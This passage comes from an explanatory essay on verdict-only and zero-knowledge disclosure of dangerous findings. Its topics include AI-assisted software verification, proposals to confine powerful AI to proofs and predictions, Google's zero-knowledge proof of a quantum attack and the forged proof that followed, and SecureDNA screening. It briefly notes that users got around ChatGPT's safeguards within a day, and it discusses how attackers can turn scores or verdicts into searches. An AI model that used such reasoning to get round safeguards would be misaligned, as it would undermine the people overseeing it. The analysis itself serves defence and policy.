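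Verification used to be far slower. The usual comparison is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's hardware. Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years. This comparison makes the new project look somewhat better than it should, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, a much stronger property than not crashing. The new project's time is also measured in calendar weeks rather than person-years, and Anthropic's post lists 15 authors. Even so, earlier methods could not have covered 123 existing libraries in weeks.

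The guarantees apply only to the chosen entry points and do not show that the libraries have no other bugs, according to EconoTimes. The proofs assume that the program runs as a single thread (one sequence of steps) with a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET adds that they don't cover problems caused by faulty hardware or by linking to other code while the program runs. A program can also satisfy the whole claim and still send a patient's records to the wrong person, because that isn't a crash.

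The project also modeled RISC-V processors, while many real systems run on x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A week later, the security firms Zellic and V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that verifying compiled code, as Anthropic's team also did, removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

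As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the main difficulty has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. Another part of Anthropic's project shows how a specification can differ from the software it describes. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases, which leaves roughly 850 programs that behaved differently, all of them known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed those differences, because it covered only whether the new interpreter follows the formal description.

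*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification has remained rare: missing tools, high costs, and the risk that nobody adopts the verified code. AI clearly helps with the cost. It helps less with adoption, since maintainers still have to accept any changes a proof required, and users still have to install the new version.

### Confining powerful AI to proofs and predictions

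Several researchers have proposed similar limits for AI systems much more capable than today's. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, 2017) describes a "low bandwidth" oracle, a question-answering system that can transmit only a small amount of information, to stop it from manipulating the people who read its answers. This limit is meant to protect users, whereas a designer worried about misuse has to assume that some users will try to cause harm.

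Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a proof that covers all inputs, or an upper limit on the probability of harm. They argue that tests can't provide such a guarantee because testers may miss a serious failure. For example, ChatGPT's developer evaluated it for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

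They do address misuse, pointing out that people will actively try to break a system's safety measures and that, after ordinary testing, an attacker may always be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were. They also write that stronger guarantees will become increasingly critical for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that provably never contributes to serious harm would refuse a harmful request from a criminal as reliably as from anyone else.

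A guarantee covers only what its specification forbids, and an attacker who builds a system can write the specification to suit themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation, and they acknowledge that technical solutions are insufficient unless people adopt them globally. They also require the world model to include every future effect relevant to safety. For the phishing email that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the world model would have to cover an attachment that the system never sees. A proof about a program avoids this problem because it concerns only the code and the stated assumptions.

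Yoshua Bengio and another group of colleagues make a related proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but would not act in the world or have goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would give explicit estimates of uncertainty. The system could also serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

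The paper lists misuse by malicious actors and loss of human control among the risks of AI agents. Removing the system's own goals addresses loss of control more directly than misuse, because a person can still use the system to pursue harmful goals. An accurate prediction of whether a plan will work is as useful to a saboteur as to a safety engineer. The guardrail would help against misuse, but only for agents whose operators keep it switched on.

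### How attackers can use a verdict

Proofs and flaws are two sides of the same claim. If a program does not handle every input safely, then

there is some *x* in *X* for which *S*(*x*) is false,

and the most direct way to prove this is to produce such an *x*. *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, a preprint on how to evaluate coding models, describes a successful proof of the negation as a concrete counterexample that shows where the code violates its specification. The program's owner can use the counterexample to write a patch. An intruder can use it as a starting point for an exploit, although an input that crashes a program is usually still some way from a break-in.

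An unfinished proof can also be informative, because if every step but one succeeds, either the argument needs more work or the program has a flaw at that step. During Anthropic's project, Claude found hundreds of errors that earlier testing had missed, according to OpenNET, including a memory flaw in the widely used library libexpat. Claude also prepared fixes. Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar case, in which the head of Anthropic's coding tool asked Claude Opus 5.5 to restate some of the company's software in a formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes.

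A model that is good at proving software safe is also good at finding the flaws that make software unsafe. A finished proof favors defenders, but the skill of proving also helps attackers, because anyone with unrestricted use of the model can ask it to look for counterexamples instead. To favor defenders, a system has to release proofs and withhold what failed proof attempts reveal about the software.

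Scores are harder to make safe because they can guide a search in either direction. Suppose a system gives each candidate a score *f*, and a careful user looks for the candidate with the lowest *f*. A user with the opposite aim needs only the same scores to look for the highest. Scores also let users search step by step, because they can see after each small change whether they are getting closer.

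*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a drug-discovery company. The company's software proposed new molecules and used a model that predicted toxicity to avoid harmful ones. For a conference on the security implications of new technology, the researchers reversed that preference so that the software favored toxicity. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. The researchers made none of these molecules and had only predicted scores, so the number that are truly dangerous is unknown.

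The toxicity model returned only a score, so by its output format it would count as a verdict-only system. That format offered no protection, because the company had both the scoring model and the software that proposed candidates on its own computers, and could run them together as often as it liked. A remote service that limited the number of answers would have made the same search much slower. The study is old, and its software was far less general than current models, but the reversal would work on any score that tracks harm accurately.

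Returning only a yes or no instead of a score slows a search but does not prevent it. An attacker can take candidates from another source, such as an open-weight model, and submit each one for a verdict. If one candidate in a thousand is good, the attacker will need about a thousand verdicts on average to find one. The service then picks out the good candidates, a task the weaker model does badly.

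### Restrictions and their costs

One response is to limit how many answers each user gets. If the bicycle lock stops responding after ten tries, someone who can only guess the whole code has a 0.1% chance of opening it. If users can ask questions that halve the possibilities, ten answers leave about ten codes, and the chance of picking the right one is roughly 10%. How well a limit works therefore depends on what users can ask. It also weakens if one person can open many accounts, since a thousand accounts with ten tries each cover all 10,000 codes. Companies that screen DNA orders face similar repeated probing.

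Experimental evidence suggests that shortening the answers is not enough without such a limit. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues made near-perfect copies of some simple models using only the answers from online prediction services. Those answers included how confident the model was in each prediction. The researchers found that copying could still work under the obvious countermeasure of dropping the confidence numbers and returning only the predicted category.

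Query limits burden honest users because a verdict without an explanation leads them to submit more queries. A programmer who learns only that a program failed has to guess at the cause, change something and submit it again. A team that revises its code dozens of times a day would also want a new verdict after each revision. To the service's operator, these repeated submissions can look much like an attacker's search.

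A service could instead check only what the user owns, so an attacker couldn't use it on other people's software. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a free service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects, applies a similar rule by requiring a project's core maintainers to enroll it. The service returns full reports rather than verdicts, so its protection depends entirely on controlling who receives them. Enrolled projects get the reports without waiting for a human review. Anthropic had reviewed more than 6,000 reports for other projects by October 2026, and acknowledges that the reviews slow disclosure.

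This rule excludes some honest users. OSS Scanner usually rejects brand-new projects and most forks, which are modified copies of existing projects. Under the rule, a hospital also cannot check software its supplier owns, and an independent researcher cannot check anything someone else owns. The rule is also hard to apply to shared code. An attacker who builds a program around a public library legitimately owns that program, and any flaw the check finds in the library will also be in everyone else's copy. The ownership rule gives the least protection to popular libraries, where a flaw does the most damage.

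The service could also publish only proofs that a program is safe. When it finds no proof, it would publish nothing, whether the program has a flaw or the proof was too difficult. This keeps counterexamples from attackers, but a missing proof still gives them some information, and it gives them more as the service gets better at proving programs safe. Suppose that 20 of 100 programs have a flaw, and the service never certifies a flawed program. If it certifies 30% of the 80 sound ones, 76 programs remain without a proof, and 26% of them have a flaw. If it certifies 90% of the sound ones, 28 programs remain, and 71% of them have a flaw.

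This approach gives the least help to the people who need it most, the owners of flawed programs. They get no certificate, no location for the flaw and no way to tell whether the program is flawed or the proof was too hard to find. The service could send the counterexample privately to a confirmed maintainer and publish only the certificates. That would restore most of the benefit to defenders, but part of their advantage would then come from who receives the information rather than from the form of the output. Zero-knowledge proofs are another option, since they can convince an outsider that a flaw exists without showing what it is.

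Anthropic released more of its results on the 123 libraries than a policy of positive certificates would allow. EconoTimes reports that the company is publishing proofs for the targets that needed no code changes, along with specifications for the targets it could not prove. Other researchers can use those specifications to attempt the missing proofs, but attackers can also use them to decide where to look for flaws. For now, a missing proof is weak evidence of a flaw, because an attempt may fail only because the proof is long or awkward. The evidence will become stronger as provers improve, so maintainers have a reason to work through the unproved targets soon.

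## Zero-knowledge proofs: showing that an attack exists without revealing it

When a verdict-only service finds a flaw, its operator can publish the evidence, which attackers may use, or keep it secret and ask everyone to trust the verdict. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this choice, at least in theory, because it convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. In March 2026 Google used it to announce a quantum attack on widely used cryptography that needs fewer computing resources than earlier attacks, while keeping the details secret. Within about two months, outsiders had forged a better-looking proof and an independent researcher had published circuits that need similar resources.

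### Prover, verifier and a locked box

The prover knows a secret, and the verifier wants to be convinced of something about it. Suppose Ana claims to know the code to a strongbox, and Ben doubts it. Ben writes a random six-digit number on a slip of paper, locks it in the box and leaves the room. Ana opens the box, reads the slip and locks the box again. When Ben returns, she tells him the number. He is now convinced that she knows the code, but he has learned nothing about the code itself, because she told him only the number he wrote.

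Ben could abuse this procedure by bringing someone else's box with the same code, so that Ana reads out a slip he has never seen. To prevent this, Ana writes the number down, seals it in an envelope and puts the envelope on the table. Ben then says what the number is, and Ana opens the envelope only if he is right.

A zero-knowledge proof must have three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts it. Ana knows the code, so she can always read the slip.
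- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the verifier almost certainly rejects it, whatever the prover tries. Someone without the code has one chance in a million of guessing Ben's number, and one in a trillion of guessing correctly twice.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier sees nothing that they could not have produced without the prover. Ben could have chosen a number, sealed it in an envelope and acted out both parts.

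Formally, zero knowledge requires that every efficient verifier have a simulator. This is an efficient program that doesn't have the secret but can produce a record of the exchange that nobody can feasibly distinguish from a real one.

If Ben could have staged the whole exchange, a recording of it will not convince anyone else. To publish a proof for everyone, the prover needs a source of random challenges that neither side controls. The usual solution is the Fiat-Shamir heuristic, which uses a hash function to compute the challenges from the prover's own material. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

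### Commitments

Ana's envelope is a commitment. It hides the number and keeps her from changing it until she opens the envelope. The digital version is a published fingerprint of a hidden document, usually its hash. When the owner later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the document existed earlier and hasn't changed. If the document is short, the owner should add a long random string before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could find the document by hashing every possibility, which for a four-digit code means only 10,000 hashes.

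Anthropic used commitments when it announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. They therefore described many findings only in general terms and published hashes of more than a dozen reports and exploits. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party.

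Until then, readers could check little. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about the files' contents, which "could be empty". Anthropic has since set up a public ledger with one hash for each finding, and adds details as disclosure proceeds. The commitment dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so outsiders can rely only on the day it appeared.

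A bare hash doesn't reveal which program is affected, so it gives attackers almost nothing, but defenders can't act on it either. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that the hidden document has a particular property, such as containing a working exploit for a named program.

### Proofs that a program has a flaw

Researchers had worked on such proofs for several years before Google's announcement. A security analyst who publishes a flaw may harm the software's users, but if the analyst reports it privately, the vendor may ignore it. *Cheesecloth* (2023) presents zero-knowledge proofs as a solution, because the analyst could show the public that the flaw is real without revealing what it is.

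The statement to prove has the form

there is some *w* for which running *P* on *w* for *T* steps reaches a forbidden state,

where *P* is the public program, *w* is the prover's secret input and *T* is the length of the run. A forbidden state might be one in which the program writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. Software translates the run into a long list of simple logical conditions, and the prover shows in zero knowledge that some secret input meets all of them.

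Much of this work came from SIEVE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) reports two early demonstrations. A team led by Galois took about eight minutes to prove that GRIT, an image-conversion tool for Game Boy Advance software, contained a known memory flaw. A team at the security firm Trail of Bits locked a smart lock, discarded the key and proved that an undisclosed exploit could open it. The Trail of Bits proofs of various flaws ranged from 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes, and a desktop computer took 23 to 256 seconds to check each one.

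The methods then became faster. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports that the time for the GRIT task fell from 17 minutes in October 2020 to 1 minute 33 seconds in March 2024. Galois also built Cheesecloth, which handles programs written in C, C++ and Rust. It produced proofs for a memory error in the video library FFmpeg and for Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Developers had already fixed all of these flaws, so the tests showed that the method worked, but not how well it would work on a flaw that was still secret.

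In *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (2023), Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues addressed the harder task of proving that someone can exploit a flaw in compiled software, without needing its source code. An analyst seeking a reward now often sends a video of the exploit at work, for example launching the calculator on a machine where that should be impossible, but videos are easy to fake. The researchers modeled the MSP430, a small processor common in low-power devices, and proved statements about what a program does on it. Their system handles 216 processor instructions per second and produces 119 kilobytes of proof for each. A modern laptop executes a million instructions in well under a millisecond, but proving a run of that length at this rate would take about 77 minutes and produce 119 gigabytes of proof.

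Green and colleagues suggest that a company could verify a proof, agree on a reward and put the money in escrow before it sees the exploit. They also suggest that an analyst could post the proof to warn users if the developer refuses to act or has stopped maintaining the software. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a similar use for blockchains, where a proof could show that a hidden series of transactions drains an account.

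Green and colleagues' method doesn't cover attacks that depend on the physical behavior of chips, and its proofs reveal how many steps the exploit takes. They warn that an analyst who picks the wrong statement to prove can produce a valid proof of something meaningless. They also acknowledge that people who sell exploits to criminals could use the same proofs to reassure buyers. They answer that this doesn't help anyone discover or use a flaw, and that it might make the markets easier to monitor. The first point seems right, but less fraud would also make the market work better for criminals, and the paper offers no evidence on monitoring.

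Defenders benefit more clearly when the proof shows that a program is safe. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) combines zero-knowledge proofs with formal verification, so that a company can show its secret software meets a public specification. This could help a hospital that is not allowed to inspect its supplier's code.

### Google's claim about elliptic curves

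Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, software updates, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. It uses a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. A user picks a secret number *k*, uses a fast shortcut to add up *k* copies of a fixed point, and publishes the result as a public key. Recovering *k* from the public key is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. No published method lets ordinary computers solve it at the usual key length of 256 bits, but a large quantum computer could, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

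How large the machine must be depends on the quantum circuit, the sequence of operations that carries out the algorithm. Researchers mostly count the circuit's logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the machine's error-corrected units of memory, and each may need hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive basic operations, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

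In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two quantum circuits for attacking secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. The earlier design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit in 18 to 23 minutes. If the machine did the first half of the work in advance, it could recover a private key 9 to 12 minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment in progress. No quantum computer of this size exists yet.

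Quantum researchers normally publish their circuits, as Google had done for its work on RSA. Craig Gidney, a co-author who found the improvement, recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that there was pushback against publishing this time; the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise.

Babbush and colleagues argue that detailed attack designs could help attackers, and that replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes far longer than an ordinary software fix. But withholding estimates of the computing resources an attack needs is also risky, because people who overestimate them may delay the move to post-quantum cryptography. Publishing an estimate without evidence can damage cryptocurrencies by causing an unfounded scare, since their value depends on public confidence. A zero-knowledge proof would let outsiders check the estimate without seeing the design. Babbush and Neven (2026),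 in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that Google consulted the US government, and urge other research teams to adopt the same approach.

### What the proof covered

Google proved a statement about one subroutine, the addition of two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the cost of the attack. Although the circuit is meant for a quantum computer, it uses only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently on one input at a time. The team wrote a program that takes the secret circuit as its input and does four things:

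1. It computes the circuit's hash, which serves as a public commitment.
2. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, following the Fiat-Shamir heuristic.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input and checks that the answer is correct.
4. It counts the qubits and gates and checks that they are within the stated limits.

The team ran this program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that simulates a processor and produces a proof that a given program ran correctly on some hidden input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* illustrates this with a program that adds two private numbers. The proof shows that the sum is 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

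For the smaller circuit, the proved limits were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates per addition. The rest is ordinary arithmetic. The full attack handles the key in 16-bit pieces, which requires 2 × 256/16 = 32 additions, and known shortcuts remove four of them. Each addition also needs 3 × 2^16 gates to look up values in a table. The total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates,

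within the announced 90 million. Sixteen more qubits bring the memory to 1,191. The same calculation for the other circuit gives about 64 million gates and 1,441 qubits.

The tests do not show that the circuit is always right. A circuit that gives a wrong answer on a fraction *p* of all inputs passes 9,024 independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^9024.

| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests |
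|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 2^−130 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 41% |

Passing is strong evidence that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, but weak evidence against rarer errors. The 0.01% in the table understates the risk from a dishonest prover. Because the test inputs depend on the circuit's bytes, the prover could keep making trivial changes to the circuit until it passed the resulting tests. With a circuit that fails on 1 input in 1,000, this would take about 8,300 attempts on average, which is easy for a computer. With one that fails on 1 in 100, no feasible number of attempts would be enough. Babbush and colleagues therefore claim only 99% correctness, which they argue is sufficient because Shor's algorithm tolerates a small share of wrong values.

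*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, a critique by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, points out that the proof doesn't cover the complete attack. Several steps rest on ordinary argument, including how errors build up over 28 additions. A rough calculation suggests that these errors aren't a serious obstacle: if each addition independently spoiled 1% of cases, about 75% would still come out right, and an attacker could repeat the run. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits also assumes that engineers can keep error rates low in machines far larger than any they have built.

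The consultancy still advised its clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography, because migrating too early is a much smaller mistake than migrating too late. Its main concern was the precedent of publishing a proof instead of the circuit. Outsiders can improve a published circuit or find mistakes in it, but a proof only lets them confirm the claim that the prover chose to make. The consultancy called for independent teams to try to reproduce the result.

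### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a zero-knowledge proof for a circuit that seemed better than Google's on every measure. The circuit appeared to use 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations instead of 17 million, and no Toffoli gates. Google's checking software accepted the proof.

The firm had found bugs in the program that Google ran inside the virtual machine, and had made no advance in quantum computing. The bugs made the program miscount the resources a circuit used and accept operations that no quantum computer could perform. The cryptography worked as designed, because the program had run and accepted the hidden input. Zero gates was obviously impossible, but the firm could have chosen any limit, and people might have believed a forger who claimed a 10% improvement.

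Google fixed the bugs and issued new proofs for the same circuits in a revised version of the paper (Babbush and colleagues). The paper's scientific claims were unaffected, and its public record notes the flaw. But between the announcement and the fix, the published proof was much weaker evidence than it appeared, and readers were in effect relying on Google's reputation.

Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software. The firm could find the bugs only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for using it. Publishing everything around the circuit therefore made it safer to keep the circuit itself secret. Formally verifying the checking program would address part of the problem, but someone would still have to specify correctly what counts as a valid circuit.

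### The independent reconstruction

The secret lasted about two months. In June 2026, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, released code and complete circuits with *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. The paper leaves the debate about disclosure aside and follows the older practice of making results fully reproducible.

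Google's own publications had already revealed the central idea. Four months before the announcement, the team's paper on a different algorithm had described a more efficient way to multiply numbers on a quantum computer. Multiplication is also the part of adding points on a curve that takes the most computation. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could connect the two, and did not expect the idea to stay secret through the year.

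*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to build the point-addition circuit that used the fewest resources, measured as the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. An automatic checker tested every entry, and participants could build on one another's work. By July 26, less than four months after Google's announcement, the best score had fallen from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion, half of Google's figure. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both this paper and Google's.

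The contest task was slightly easier than the full attack because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. Long and colleagues therefore built a variant suitable for the full attack, and this variant still needed fewer qubits and gates than Google's circuit. They caution that the circuits can't be formally ranked because the teams count resources differently.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Design published |
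|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, variant for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

### Gidney's case for open publication

After the reconstruction, Gidney gave three reasons to expect the method to fail in similar cases, even when earlier papers don't reveal the idea.

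First, announcing a solution and refusing to share it makes people curious, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Gidney mentions that the paper had already prompted a public challenge on point addition.

Second, knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.

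The third reason is coercion. A proof shows who holds the secret, so a violent criminal or a hostile government would know whom to threaten. Gidney thinks this would make such a proof extremely unwise if suitable quantum computers already existed, and concludes that "we should just publish openly."

The first two reasons apply to any announcement that leaves out the details, with or without a proof. A proof may strengthen both effects, because it assures rivals that the claim is true. Open publication still gives attackers the method on the first day, so these reasons show only that the delay gained by secrecy may be short. That delay has to be weighed against the drawbacks of secrecy. Outsiders could not check the design or build on it, and the forged proof briefly made even the numbers doubtful. Coercion is a stronger argument for openness, because nobody needs to threaten a researcher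 for a published circuit. Saying nothing would also avoid coercion, but it would leave defenders unaware of the attack.

Google's original argument still has some merit. The proof gave defenders a well-supported estimate in March, and Schrottenloher's circuits later confirmed it. The two months of secrecy probably did little harm, but they also did little good because nobody had a machine that could run the circuits. The secret would have had to last until such a machine existed or until most users had moved to post-quantum cryptography. Google's target for that move is 2029.

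Zero-knowledge proofs are more promising for ordinary software flaws, which developers can often patch within weeks or months. Keeping a flaw's details secret for 60 days may be enough to protect many of a program's users, but such a short delay is of little use against an attack that is still years away. Even for ordinary flaws, Trail of Bits argues that a proof can show that a patch is important but can't replace eventually releasing the details, which defenders also learn from.

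### The method and the news

A zero-knowledge proof hides the method behind the statement it proves. Studying Google's proof will not help anyone reconstruct the circuit, as long as the cryptography behind the proof holds. (That cryptography itself uses elliptic curves, and Babbush and colleagues note that a large enough quantum computer could forge such a proof.) The statement is public, so rivals learned that a circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates existed. The team also acknowledged revealing two general features of the design, which it considered unsurprising because other recent work shared them.

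Just knowing that a better attack exists can change what an attacker does. Suppose a search for one would cost $1 million and the result would be worth $5 million. If there is a 10% chance that a better attack exists, the search has an expected value of $500,000, which is less than it costs. A proof that one exists raises the expected value to as much as $5 million, so the search becomes worthwhile even though no part of the method has leaked.

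AI makes it cheaper to search for a flaw. In the Mythos Preview tests, a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years (Carlini and colleagues). Someone with a similar model who sees a proof that a named program has a serious flaw knows which program to search. The ECDSA.Fail contest suggests that AI also makes it cheaper to search for attack circuits, at least where a computer can check each attempt automatically.

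Zero-knowledge proofs pass the equal-access test only if defenders can act on the news that an attack exists while attackers still need the method. Everyone receives the same proof, but a company that learns its software has an exploitable flaw can switch it off or restrict its use that day. The owner of an old bitcoin wallet can move the coins to an address whose public key is still hidden. But if defenders need years to respond and attackers can rediscover the method in two months, defenders lose most of the advantage.

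A prover can reveal less by proving a vaguer statement. Google could have proved only that its circuit needed fewer than 2,000 qubits, which would have given rivals a less exact target but also given planners a less useful estimate. In principle, a company could also prove that it can break at least one of ten listed algorithms without revealing which. This might suit Anthropic and OpenAI, which have not named the algorithms affected by their December 2026 findings, but it would work only if the attack took little enough computation to demonstrate. Organizations would know that at least one of the algorithms was unsafe, but they would have to replace all ten or guess which to replace.

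## Screening DNA orders without exposing the list of dangerous sequences

Companies that make DNA to order need to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, but the full list could help someone plan an attack or avoid detection. The orders are sensitive too, because they often contain customers' trade secrets. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, uses cryptography to make the comparison while keeping both the list and the orders private. It helps suppliers who want to avoid making dangerous DNA, but nothing in the system makes them use it.

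DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, written as A, C, G and T. Researchers type the sequence they want into a supplier's website, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Its many uses include developing vaccines and cancer treatments. In 2002 scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA, at a cost of more than $10 per letter. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024), which describes SecureDNA.

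### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier's software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Cells read DNA three letters at a time to build proteins, and several three-letter groups can stand for the same building block. Two quite different pieces of DNA can therefore produce the same protein, so screening software often compares the protein the order would produce as well as the DNA.

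If nothing matches, the supplier makes the DNA. If something does, the software flags the order, and a trained person usually reviews the match. The supplier then checks the customer, for example by confirming that they work at a real laboratory with a reason to use the sequence. Sometimes it asks the laboratory's biosafety officer whether the customer has permission to work with the organism. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer. Depending on what the checks find, the supplier fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

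The industry began screening DNA orders voluntarily. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure for checking sequences and customers. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that the consortium's members account for about 80% of global DNA synthesis.

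### False alarms when dangerous orders are rare

Even very accurate software will mostly flag harmless orders, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose that suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous, and that the software catches all 10. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless orders, it produces

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Only 10 of about 1,010 flagged orders are then dangerous, or roughly 1%. If each flag takes half an hour to review, staff spend about 500 hours on false alarms.

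| Harmless orders flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter strands that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The system would have denied 0.41% of the genes. The researchers checked the flagged sequences and found that all came from the listed pathogens or close relatives, so they counted no false alarms. With zero in 150,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 50,000, or 20 false alarms in a million orders.

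That count treats a flag as correct whenever the software has identified the sequence correctly, even if the order is harmless, as a vaccine laboratory's can be. If 0.41% of the million orders were denied, that would be 4,100 orders, nearly all of them presumably from legitimate researchers. Suppliers have to find out who is ordering, because these researchers and the 10 dangerous customers may order the same sequence, and better matching can't tell them apart.

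SecureDNA automates part of this customer check. A biosafety officer can sign a digital token that lists the organisms a laboratory has permission to study. The laboratory sends the token with its order, and the system ignores matches to those organisms. It also notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department.

### Why the list and the orders are sensitive

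Someone who knew exactly what the list covered could look for dangerous sequences it left out. Adding a newly recognized threat to a public list would also draw attention to the threat. Baum and colleagues wanted scientists to be able to add such a threat without revealing it to the companies that screen orders, or even to the people who run the system.

Much of the list is already public, because governments publish lists of controlled pathogens and scientists have published many of their genomes. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, an independent security review by Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), reports that the SecureDNA team made this point and said secrecy matters mainly for the few recently discovered hazards that are not yet widely known. The reviewers consider secrecy an important goal and point out that a much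 simpler design would be enough if the list did not have to be secret. Every entry in the version that Baum and colleagues tested was a public hazard, so the test did not show how well the system protects an unpublished one.

Customers also want privacy, because competitors could learn from a drug company's orders which protein it is working on. The supplier has to see the order to make it, but the customer may not want it forwarded to an outside screening service. Some laboratories buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on the premises, partly to keep their designs private, which they couldn't do if a screening service had to read every design.

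### SecureDNA's protocol

SecureDNA divides the work between the supplier, a group of keyservers and a database. The keyservers hold a secret key, and the database holds a scrambled version of the list. An order goes through six steps:

1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, called windows. The shortest are 30 letters long.
2. It disguises each window with a fresh random number and sends the result to the keyservers.
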